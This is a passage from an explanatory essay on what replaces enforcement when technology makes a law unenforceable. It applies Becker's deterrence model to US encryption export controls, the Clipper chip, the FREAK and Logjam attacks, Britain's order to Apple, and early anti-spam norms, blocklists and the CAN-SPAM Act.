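# What takes over when technology makes a law unenforceable: encryption, spam, music and AI

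## What makes a rule enforceable, and what can replace enforcement

A law is enforceable when the authorities can punish enough of the people who break it to change what most people do. New technology has several times taken that ability away while the law stayed in force. In the United States this happened to export controls on encryption (the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can read them), to rules against junk email, and to copyright in recorded music. In some of these cases, but not all, something else took over the law's job. Governments that want to control artificial intelligence may have the same problem, since a finished AI model is a computer file that is easy to copy.

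In the 1990s, a song on a compact disc was fairly safe from mass copying. Peer-to-peer file sharing, in which users' computers send files directly to one another, removed most of that protection. Lessig's *Law Regulating Code Regulating Law* (2003) points out that the technology had changed while the law stayed the same. Kaminski's *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which lawmakers write a rule with a certain setting in mind and a new technology can alter that setting without changing the rule's wording. Copyright developed when copying took money and effort. Those barriers prevented much of the copying that the law prohibited, and nobody had needed to write them into a statute.

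### Becker's model of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968. Criminals in this model are ordinary people whose costs and benefits happen to differ from other people's. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the essay, assumes that a person commits an offence when it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Call the gain from the offence Y, the chance of conviction p, and the punishment, converted into money, f. The expected benefit is then

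EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where U turns money into satisfaction. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to Y − pf. If Y is the gain over the best lawful alternative, the punishment deters the offence when **pf > Y**.

The weak point in enforcement is p, which Becker defines as the share of all offences that end in a conviction. Convictions cost money for police, judges, juries and equipment, so an authority with a fixed budget can afford a roughly fixed number of them, and p falls as offences multiply.

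An invented example shows how quickly enforcement can fail as copying spreads. Suppose that copying an album saves a listener $15, the fine is $1,000, and the authorities can convict 500 people a year. If 10,000 people each copy one album, each runs a 5 percent risk of conviction. The expected fine is $50, so an ordinary listener buys the record, and only those with more to gain, such as bootleggers, copy it. If copying then becomes nearly free and a million people do it, the risk falls to 0.05 percent and the expected fine to 50 cents. The tipping point is about 33,000 copiers. Above that, the expected fine is less than the $15 saved, and each additional copier lowers it further.

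Anonymity lowers the expected fine further by making each conviction take more work. If identifying a copier takes five times as much work, convictions fall from 500 to 100 and the expected fine drops to 10 cents. For a copier in a country whose courts will not cooperate, p is about zero, so the size of the fine hardly matters.

Raising the fine is a cheap way to try to restore deterrence, but it may not work. To deter the listener in the example again, the fine would have to rise from $1,000 to $150,000. Becker saw the appeal, since catching people is expensive and setting a higher fine costs almost nothing. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. He thought that English-speaking countries had leaned this way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when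 the penalty looks far too harsh. Offenders also seem to respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies that usually found this, and he infers that offenders like risk, at least in the range those estimates cover. If they do, a hundredfold increase in the fine does not make up for a hundredfold drop in the chance of paying it.

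A rule is unenforceable when no affordable amount of policing would let the authorities apply it to enough violators to change what most people do. A rule that people often break can still be enforceable. Drivers exceed speed limits every day, yet police can slow the traffic on a road by installing cameras, and how many to buy is a choice. Becker's essay is about that choice, and he concludes that the best number of offences is usually above zero. Unlike a repealed rule, an unenforceable rule that stays on the books still has some effect. Prosecutors can use it against a conspicuous offender, and a company with an office and a bank account will probably go on obeying it.

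### What can take over

*The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) lists four forces that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which Lessig means the physical world or, online, software and hardware. Governments can use all four. To cut smoking, a legislature can ban it, tax cigarettes (the market), pay for advertisements against them (norms) or limit the nicotine in them (architecture). Law and norms punish people after they act, whereas markets and architecture constrain them as they act.

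When the probability of punishment, p, collapses, five things might replace enforcement. Becker's inequality helps distinguish them because each changes a different part of it.

A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that people uphold through conscience, reputation or exclusion, without the state. It adds a deterrent that does not depend on the police. Someone who would feel ashamed of copying an album has a reason not to do it even when p is zero. Becker allowed for this by including "law-abidingness" in his catch-all variable for other influences on crime.

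A technical control is a feature of a device, program or network that blocks, limits or reveals an act without relying on anyone's decision to obey. In the best-known early statement of the idea, *Lex Informatica*, the law professor Joel Reidenberg (1998) argued that a network's design imposes rules on its users, and that policymakers should understand and use those rules. Kaminski borrows his example of web browsers. Unlike a printed magazine, a browser records which pages a person visits, so engineers had in effect set a rule on privacy before any legislature did. The strongest technical controls make disobedience impossible. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, mention golf carts that use satellite positioning and cannot leave the permitted path.

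Technical controls can also restrict more than the law would. In the 1990s Congress tried to keep pornography away from children online, and the Supreme Court struck down its first attempt. Parents and libraries turned to filtering software, some of which, Lessig notes, also blocked websites that criticised filtering. A court can correct an overbroad statute, but a family with a bad filter may never find out which sites it blocks.

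Pressure on intermediaries works by changing who has to obey. An intermediary is a firm that others depend on to act, such as an internet provider, a host, a bank, an app store or a cloud company. A dozen firms with local staff and assets are easier to find than a million users, and for those firms p is close to one. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu built a 2006 book on this observation. According to a review by Movius (2007), *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?*, the book mainly argues that governments still control much of what happens online by coercing intermediaries on their own territory. France, for instance, forced Yahoo to restrict the sale of Nazi paraphernalia there.

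Enforcement depends on a chokepoint, a stage that most of an activity must pass through and that few actors control. Lessig's 1999 article proposed a law requiring browsers to offer a children's mode, which would tell websites to withhold adult material. He thought it would work because two companies then made 90 percent of browsers and were "too prominent to hide." With two hundred small browser makers scattered around the world, the same law would probably have failed.

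A better legal alternative reduces the motive to break the law, because Y measures the gain over the best lawful option. In the album example, the expected fine had fallen to 50 cents, too little to deter someone who gains $15 by copying. But if a lawful service were only 40 cents worse for listeners than copying, counting both price and inconvenience, the same fine would be enough.

Adaptation reduces the harm from an offence without trying to stop the offence itself. People did a good deal of this long before the internet. Becker reports that in 1965 Americans spent about $2 billion of their own money on burglar alarms, guards, lawyers and other protection against crime, while public spending on police, courts and prisons was a little over $4 billion.

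### When norms work without the law

Norms require fewer resources than any other substitute for enforcement, and people have high hopes for them whenever enforcement fails. The best evidence on when norms work comes from settings without computers.

In 1982 the law professor Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, about stray cattle. A rancher was liable for cattle that wandered onto unfenced land in the county's "closed range" but generally not in its "open range", and the county government had redrawn the boundaries dozens of times. The legal difference had no visible effect on how neighbours settled disputes. Nearly everyone held that owners should control their animals in both areas, and *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) found that in most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

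These people kept order because they would be dealing with each other for decades over water, fences, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department. They kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. If a cow strayed once, the victim would phone its owner and put up with the loss. If it kept happening, the neighbours gossiped, then made threats, and occasionally somebody shot a cow, even though that is a crime in California.

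The system failed with one large rancher, given the pseudonym Frank Ellis, who had lived in the county for only about a decade. He let his herds roam and did not care what people said about him, so his neighbours' gossip had no effect. They also complained to the cattlemen's association, hoping he would care about the opinion of other big ranchers, but he did not. One of them finally sued him, and Ellis's insurer paid $400 to settle the case.

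The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation canal avoid ruining it. She and her colleagues compared dozens of cases. The groups that governed themselves had all set rules about who could use the resource and how much they could take, and they watched one another and punished cheats. Her laboratory experiments supported this finding. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the shared resource, but theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64. Players who could not talk put in even more. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return.

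Together, the two bodies of work suggest that norms can work without the law when a group is small and fairly stable, and its members deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can punish or exclude cheats. Ostrom found that theory's pessimistic predictions hold where people do not know each other's reputations and cannot communicate. Anonymous strangers on a global network meet few of the conditions for norms to work, though a few hundred engineers who all know each other might meet most of them.

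### How much law remains in the background

One objection is that these substitutes may just be the law working indirectly. An internet provider that cuts off a customer to avoid a lawsuit is responding to the law. The law also protects the locks on digital music and books. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break them, and Lessig complains that it protects even locks that prevent lawful uses, such as printing a short passage from an electronic book. Markets need property and contract law. One of Ostrom's conditions for lasting self-government is that the state recognises the users' right to make their own rules. Even in Shasta County, officials sometimes warned ranchers that the county would close the range if they did not rein in an offender.

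The objection is correct for intermediaries, since pressure on them is mostly legal pressure applied somewhere more convenient. It is weaker for norms. Ellickson's ranchers mostly obeyed a norm that had nothing to do with the liability rule in force where they lived, and the insurance adjusters who settled claims there barely knew which rule applied. The ranchers did have a county government to turn to against the occasional offender like Frank Ellis. Technical controls vary in how much they depend on law. A lock that one skilled person can break for everybody needs a law against breaking it, while strong encryption works without legal protection. Ződi and Bódig expect the balance between law and code to shift, with neither replacing the other, and that seems a better starting point than the slogan that code is law.

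### Terms for AI

The same questions arise for AI, including in the use of export controls. These rules require a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or to share them with foreign nationals. They are old, and governments designed them mainly for physical goods.

Compute is the processing needed to train or run an AI model, measured in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in chips. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips. These are physical objects that few companies can make, so compute looks like a chokepoint.

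Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run or alter the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep the weights secret and run the model only on their own servers, where they can refuse a request or close a customer's account. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can later stop offering the download, but they cannot get back the copies that other people already have.

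## Encryption export controls, from munitions list to default encryption

After the Second World War hardly anyone except governments and armies bought encryption equipment, so the United States put all of it on the munitions list, the State Department's catalogue of military goods. Exporters needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that software companies could barely work this way, because approval could take months and they sold through resellers who often did not know who the buyers were, or would not say. The Commerce Department ran a milder system for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. By law it had to consider whether a foreign firm would sell the customer the same thing anyway, a question the State Department could ignore.

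The controls were meant to protect eavesdropping by US intelligence agencies, which collect a great deal of foreign communication that encryption would make unreadable. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to see and influence what American companies were building. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that strong encryption would eventually become widespread.

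### Why a 40-bit key was weak

An encryption key is a secret number. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's eavesdropping and codebreaking service, made a deal with the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. The deal gave quick export approval to products with keys of up to 40 bits. People called encryption of this strength "export-grade".

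Forty bits allow 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) attacked a 40-bit message with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. A complete search at that speed takes

1.1 trillion keys ÷ 830,000 keys per second ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days.

On average the right key turns up halfway through, and the student found it in 8 days. The same computer would have had a much harder time with longer keys:

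| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | Export-grade products from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | DES, the US government standard of 1977 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 46 billion years | The Clipper chip of 1993 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 13 trillion trillion years | Online commerce by 1999 |

Using more computers shortens these times proportionally. Ten thousand such machines could try every 56-bit key in about 100 days, but a 128-bit search would still take too long to be practical.

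The National Research Council's committee found no technical reason for the 40-bit limit and attributed it to political bargaining. Diffie and Landau point out that even keys this weak would have been a serious obstacle for the NSA if just a few percent of the world's messages had used them. Interception equipment has to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, so it cannot take a week to crack each one first.

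US law never limited the encryption that Americans could use at home, but the export rules had much the same effect. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and most did not want to market and support two versions of each product. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, did sell a strong version in North American shops, but its internet version had weak 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was easier than going to a shop, so most of Netscape's American users got the weak version.

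### Public keys, PGP and the courts

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, which was awkward for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, who later wrote the history with Landau, and Martin Hellman published a way round this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys and makes one public. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it. Three mathematicians at MIT built a working system, RSA, the following year.

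At first the government tried to restrict cryptography research. The National Research Council recounts that an NSA employee warned a professional society that a conference talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The talk went ahead after the university took legal advice. The NSA also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publishing cryptography, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. Diffie and Landau think officials then realised they could not control what people discovered or published, but could still control what companies sold.

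That left free programs such as PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which the programmer Philip Zimmermann released in 1991. It encrypted email and files with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), people uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign users soon had it anyway. The government regarded posting software on the internet as exporting it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years before closing the case without charges or an explanation.

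Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, so anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and rebuild the program. The government did not try to stop this, presumably because it expected to lose a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press. It had already treated printed and electronic code differently in 1994, when an engineer named Phil Karn asked permission to export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department told him that he could export the book freely but that the disk was a munition.

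Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, got further. He argued that source code is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it is a "prior restraint", a form of advance censorship that the First Amendment nearly always forbids. He won in the trial court and again, in 1999, in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

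Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, made a similar argument in *Junger v. Daley*. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can require a licence to publish encryption code. The exemption for published material has become important again for AI model weights.

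By the mid-1990s the controls were unenforceable against individuals. Diffie and Landau report that most researchers ignored them, and that few people who posted open-source software asked for permission. The probability of punishment, Becker's p, was close to zero for a programmer with an internet connection but still close to one for Netscape or Microsoft, which had offices, shareholders and products that the NSA could inspect. Those companies kept complying until the government changed the rules.

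### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a technical control, the Clipper chip. Government engineers had designed it to go into telephones and encrypt calls with a secret 80-bit cipher called Skipjack. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between the Treasury and an agency of the Commerce Department so that neither could listen in alone. This arrangement is called key escrow. Each encrypted call would also carry a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which officials with legal authority could use with both halves of the key to decrypt the call.

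Clipper was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many of the phones itself that the chip would become the standard. Only two of the 320 comments it received in a public consultation were favourable, and 80 percent of Americans polled in March 1994 opposed the plan. Diffie objected that it threw away one of the main benefits of public-key cryptography, that users do not have to trust anybody else with their keys. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government had the keys when plenty of others were available.

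Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use Clipper without being tapped. The chip at the receiving end would decrypt a call only if the access field passed a 16-bit check, and about one random field in 65,000 would pass. A user could program a computer to generate random fields until one worked, and then send that one. The police would have a meaningless field, and the call would still have the full protection of Skipjack, whose key would have taken billions of years to find on the student's computer.

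Blaze published his paper in June 1994, and Clipper never recovered. The government kept trying to get the same access through software. It offered to let companies export products with longer keys if they deposited copies of the keys with approved agents. Later it let them export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", which was essentially the same as escrow. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that a system on the scale the government wanted would be less secure and far more expensive than ordinary encryption. A year later the government allowed 56-bit exports without requiring key recovery, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

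Clipper was a voluntary technical control, and almost everyone refused it. To make it compulsory, the government would have had to ban the alternatives, including PGP, which was already on computers all over the world.

### The rules change

The first big relaxation came in late 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Exporters still needed a licence for most strong products. Opponents of the controls kept arguing that foreign companies were taking the business, and in June 1999 they got data to support this. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, most with keys of 112 bits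 or more. One German firm, Brokat, had grown from almost nothing to half of the European market in internet banking software. It entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly paid for the survey, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Hoffman and colleagues found most of the new products by searching the web, so they counted advertised products and had no figures for how many people used them. A National Research Council committee had looked at an earlier version of the survey, for which the surveyors had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products they listed. Some of the manuals revealed elementary mistakes, and one British program accepted a password of a single character. The committee had no reason to think that similar American products were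 any better.

Politics had turned against the controls by then anyway. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, had sponsored a bill to lift most of them. Diffie and Landau list several other pressures. Online shopping needed encryption, and volunteers around the world were writing open-source software that no export office could supervise. The military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with decent security. News of ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, had made European governments much less willing to follow American policy. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. In September 1999 Gore announced that the government would drop most of the restrictions. The administration kept its legal powers by changing the regulations itself before Congress could change the law.

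Under the rules of January 2000, key length mostly stopped mattering. A company could export a mass-market product to nearly any customer outside government after a one-time review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. People could post free source code online if they notified the Commerce Department. That July the government dropped the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other allies.

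Some requirements survived. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern." The Commerce Department later reduced the paperwork. In 2021, for example, it stopped requiring notice of published source code that uses standard cryptography. But encryption is still on the control list, and companies that sell it abroad must classify their products and check who is buying.

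### The weak ciphers left behind

Engineers built export-grade encryption into web servers and browsers in the 1990s, and much of it was still there fifteen years after the rules changed. It did no obvious harm, since modern browsers normally requested stronger encryption. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that made browsers use the weak version.

The 1992 deal limited message keys to 40 bits, and it also limited the RSA keys that a browser and a server use to agree on a message key to 512 bits. (RSA keys are longer because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every value.) *Attack of the week* (Green, 2015) explains how the FREAK attack exploited these 512-bit keys. An attacker sits between the browser and the server and changes the browser's request into one for export-grade encryption. If the server still supports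 it, it sends back a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker factors the key and can then read the traffic. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent about $100 to crack such a key from the NSA's website.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade RSA. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted it, as did 26.3 percent of all secure web servers. A week later the figures were 6.5 and 11.8 percent. An attack also required a vulnerable browser and a position on the network between browser and server, so although these servers put visitors at risk, few visitors can have been attacked. Still, once operators had a reason to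 fix the vulnerable trusted servers, most of those servers were fixed within a week.

A related attack called Logjam followed in May 2015. It used the export-grade version of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the other common way to agree on a key, which relies on a large prime number. Many servers used the same prime, and most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so an attacker could do that work once and reuse the result. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues did this for the most common 512-bit prime. They could then downgrade connections to 80 percent of the servers that still accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman, which were a small minority of the web. Americans were still among those at risk, although the United States had aimed its 1992 export rule at foreign customers.

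### Encryption by default

Lifting the controls did not lead most people to encrypt their messages. Diffie and Landau, writing soon after the rules changed, called the protected share of the world's communications "minuscule." PGP had been free for almost a decade, but it took effort to learn, and it worked only if the recipient had it too.

Most people started encrypting when companies did it for them, so they didn't have to decide anything or know what a key was. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing how widely the agency spied on internet traffic, and customers lost trust in American technology firms. Kehl and colleagues write that the firms responded by encrypting more of their web traffic and offering end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. In September 2014 Apple announced that its new iPhone software would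 encrypt phones by default, and Google said the same about Android a few days later. WhatsApp finished switching its billion or so users to end-to-end encryption in 2016.

The FBI's director, James Comey, complained that Apple and Google would let people "place themselves beyond the law." His complaint had some merit, but default encryption also gave governments a new target, because it depends on the decisions of a few very large companies. In the 1990s, a ban on PGP would have had to reach every hobbyist with a copy.

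### How governments get access now

The export controls had helped keep most of the world's traffic readable. Nothing has fully replaced them for that purpose, but governments have several narrower methods.

The oldest of these methods is wiretapping through telephone companies. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can tap them. Privacy groups won a large exception, under which a carrier does not have to decrypt anything unless it provided the encryption and has the key. A tap on an end-to-end encrypted call therefore doesn't reveal what was said, though it can still show who called whom and when.

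Cloud companies can often supply readable data when carriers can't. Phones copy photos, notes and messages to a company's servers, and if the company holds the keys to those backups, it can decrypt them and hand them over when a court orders it to. This has become a common way to get around a locked phone.

Police can also break into the device. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone that had belonged to Syed Farook, one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats this as a continuation of the fight over Clipper. The courts never settled the dispute with Apple, because the FBI dropped its demand after an outside party showed it another way to get into the phone.

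Intelligence agencies have had other ways to read encrypted traffic. The Snowden leaks showed that the NSA had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption, and suspicion fell on Dual EC, a random-number generator that the US standards agency had approved in 2006. If an attacker can predict the "random" numbers, a longer key gives no extra protection. The standards agency advised people to stop using Dual EC in 2013. Ordinary codebreaking has probably helped too. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could break a single 1,024-bit prime, and that breaking the most common one would let it eavesdrop on 18 percent of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second would let it eavesdrop on connections to two-thirds of the world's VPN servers, which carry private traffic between offices and remote workers. The researchers think the leaked documents are consistent with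 the NSA having done something like this.

Most of these methods are better suited to investigating a particular suspect than to mass surveillance. Diffie and Landau saw the same split in the 1990s. Officials publicly justified key escrow by citing terrorists and drug dealers, so their proposals shifted towards court orders against individuals. The intelligence agencies, which wanted to listen broadly and covertly, gradually lost interest.

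### Britain's order to Apple

The most important current dispute is about cloud backups. Apple offers a feature called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even under a court order. A 2016 law lets the British government give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to change its services so that investigators can get access. The government gave Apple one, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, interprets this as more or less complying, since Apple can read a British user's backups if the feature is off.

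Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. The US government objected too, because early reports suggested that the order covered Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain issued another in September, according to press reports. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) says that the new order applies only to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

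Throughout, the government refused to say whether an order existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that an admission would harm national security, and stated that the government had given Apple a notice. The news surprised few people, as Schneier (2026) remarked in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*. The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government maintains that Apple has helped the police for years and simply has to remain able to do so. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

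Britain got a result from one company, Apple, that it could never have got from millions of users. But no order to Apple will stop a careful criminal in London from encrypting files with free software before uploading them. The order affects people who use whatever encryption their phone offers, and the American export controls mostly affected the same kind of person.

### Did the controls fail?

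Many people who fought the export controls think the controls failed, including Kehl and colleagues, who conclude that the campaigners of the 1990s were right. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued while the controls were still in force that they were futile at best, because anyone abroad could download the source code of the main strong ciphers for free. If the goal was to keep strong encryption away from everyone who wanted it, these critics are clearly right. The National Research Council acknowledged that the major powers built their own encryption, which was practically unbreakable, and that export controls could do nothing about it.

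But the intelligence officials had told the committee that they wanted a delay, and there is decent evidence that they got one. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and in January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Restricting a few American products therefore kept encryption from most people who used whatever software came with their computer. Even opponents of the policy describe it as effective. Diffie and Landau say that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. In *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil liberties groups, calls the controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption.

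The length of the delay is harder to determine. The National Research Council noted that Americans barely used encryption either, and could not tell how much of this was due to the export rules and how much to a lack of interest. Web browsers started to need encryption in the mid-1990s, and companies could freely export 128-bit versions from 2000, so the controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary web users by about five years. The controls don't explain why it took until 2014 or later to reach phones and messages. Diffie and Landau attribute some of the slow start to cost and weak demand, which remained problems after the controls ended.

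Five years could still have been very valuable to the NSA. But the export controls also lost American companies sales, which one 1998 study projected at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, and left behind weak ciphers that were still turning up in 2015. Most of what the agency learned in that time is still secret, so nobody outside the government can say whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

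## Spam, from network etiquette to filters and sender authentication

Spam is email or other messages sent in bulk to people who did not ask for them, and most of it is advertising. Each extra copy costs the sender almost nothing but takes up the recipient's time. If a million people each take a second to delete a message, together they lose 278 hours. Unlike the rules on encryption, which began as law, the first rule against spam was a norm. Congress did not pass a federal law on spam until 2003, after the norm had failed.

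### The end of network etiquette

Until the early 1990s most people on the internet worked or studied at universities and research laboratories, and the US government's backbone network banned commercial traffic. Users who broke the unwritten rules faced punishments ranging from pranks and verbal abuse to hacking and death threats, according to Rebecca Coyne's essay *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

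In 1994 two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for the green card lottery, a government draw for residence permits. They posted the advertisement to more than 5,500 message boards on Usenet, a worldwide discussion system. Other users were angry, but the two lawyers published a book the same year that told other businesses how to make money online and argued that the network's customs had no legal force. They were a bit like Frank Ellis, the Shasta County rancher who ignored his neighbours' gossip. But Ellis's neighbours knew where he lived and could sue him, whereas most later spammers hid their names.

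Lemley (1998), in *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms*, explains why the old etiquette was unlikely to survive. The internet had grown from fewer than a million scientists to more than 100 million people, most of whom had never learned its customs and had no particular reason to agree with them. One courtesy Lemley mentions still exists. Website owners can post a file asking automated programs to keep out of certain pages, but the programs that obey it are mostly ones that weren't causing trouble.

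Some volunteers tried to enforce the etiquette with software. Usenet let authors withdraw their own messages by sending a cancellation, but it did not verify the sender. A program called a cancelbot could therefore forge cancellations in a spammer's name. This removed a lot of spam, but anybody could do it, and the Church of Scientology used the same method against posts it disagreed with. In some groups, cancellations came to outnumber real messages.

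A harsher punishment was the "Usenet Death Penalty", in which the administrators of Usenet's servers stopped relaying messages from an internet provider that tolerated spammers. Volunteers announced it against two large providers, UUNet and Netcom, in 1997 and 1998. Lemley thought that even the threat had significant consequences for providers. Unlike spammers, they could be identified and had customers to lose. The administrators were also a fairly small group who relied on one another to pass messages along, so they came much closer than the general public to meeting the conditions for a working norm. But a penalty against a provider also cut off thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

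### Blocklists

Administrators applied the same idea to email with blocklists. When one mail server connects to another, the receiving server looks up the sender's numerical internet address in a shared list of known spam sources. This address is hard to fake because the two machines have to exchange several messages before any email goes through. If the address is on the list, the receiving server refuses the mail or treats it as more likely to be spam. The list's maintainers find new sources with spamtraps, which are email addresses that nobody uses and that should therefore never receive anything.

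Spammers responded by infecting other people's home PCs with malicious software and sending spam through them by remote control, in networks called botnets. In 2008 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, infiltrated a large botnet called Storm and compared its machines with one blocklist. Of about 41,000 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the others were typically added within an hour and a half.

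Storm kept sending anyway. It had a huge supply of machines, and many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective defences at all.

### CAN-SPAM and the registry that never opened

Thirty-six states had laws against spam by 2003. Twenty-two of them required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, so that people could filter out advertisements, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware banned commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it in advance, a system known as opt-in.

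Congress replaced most of these rules with the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which lets a company email anyone until that person objects, an approach known as opt-out. Each advertisement must include the sender's physical address and a way to unsubscribe. The Act prohibits deceptive subject lines and some of the methods spammers used to collect addresses and send mail. It overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except for rules against deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, can sue violators, as can internet providers, but ordinary recipients cannot.

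Few spammers complied. Coyne cites MX Logic, an email security company, which reported that 97 percent of spam in 2004 violated the Act. MX Logic sold filters, so it had a reason to exaggerate the problem, but other evidence from that year also suggests the law had little effect on people who could hide.

Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to plan a "Do Not Email" list, modelled on the Do Not Call list for people who did not want telemarketing. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) concluded that such a list would fail and might even increase spam. Telephone companies bill the caller, so they have to know which number each call comes from, and investigators can follow that record. Email has no equivalent record, because only the recipient's address has to be accurate and a spammer can make up the rest of the message.

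A list of addresses would also be valuable to spammers, and the FTC worried that it would turn into a "National Do Spam Registry." Storing the addresses in scrambled form would not have prevented this. A spammer could scramble guessed addresses the same way and look for matches, and every match would be a real person's address.

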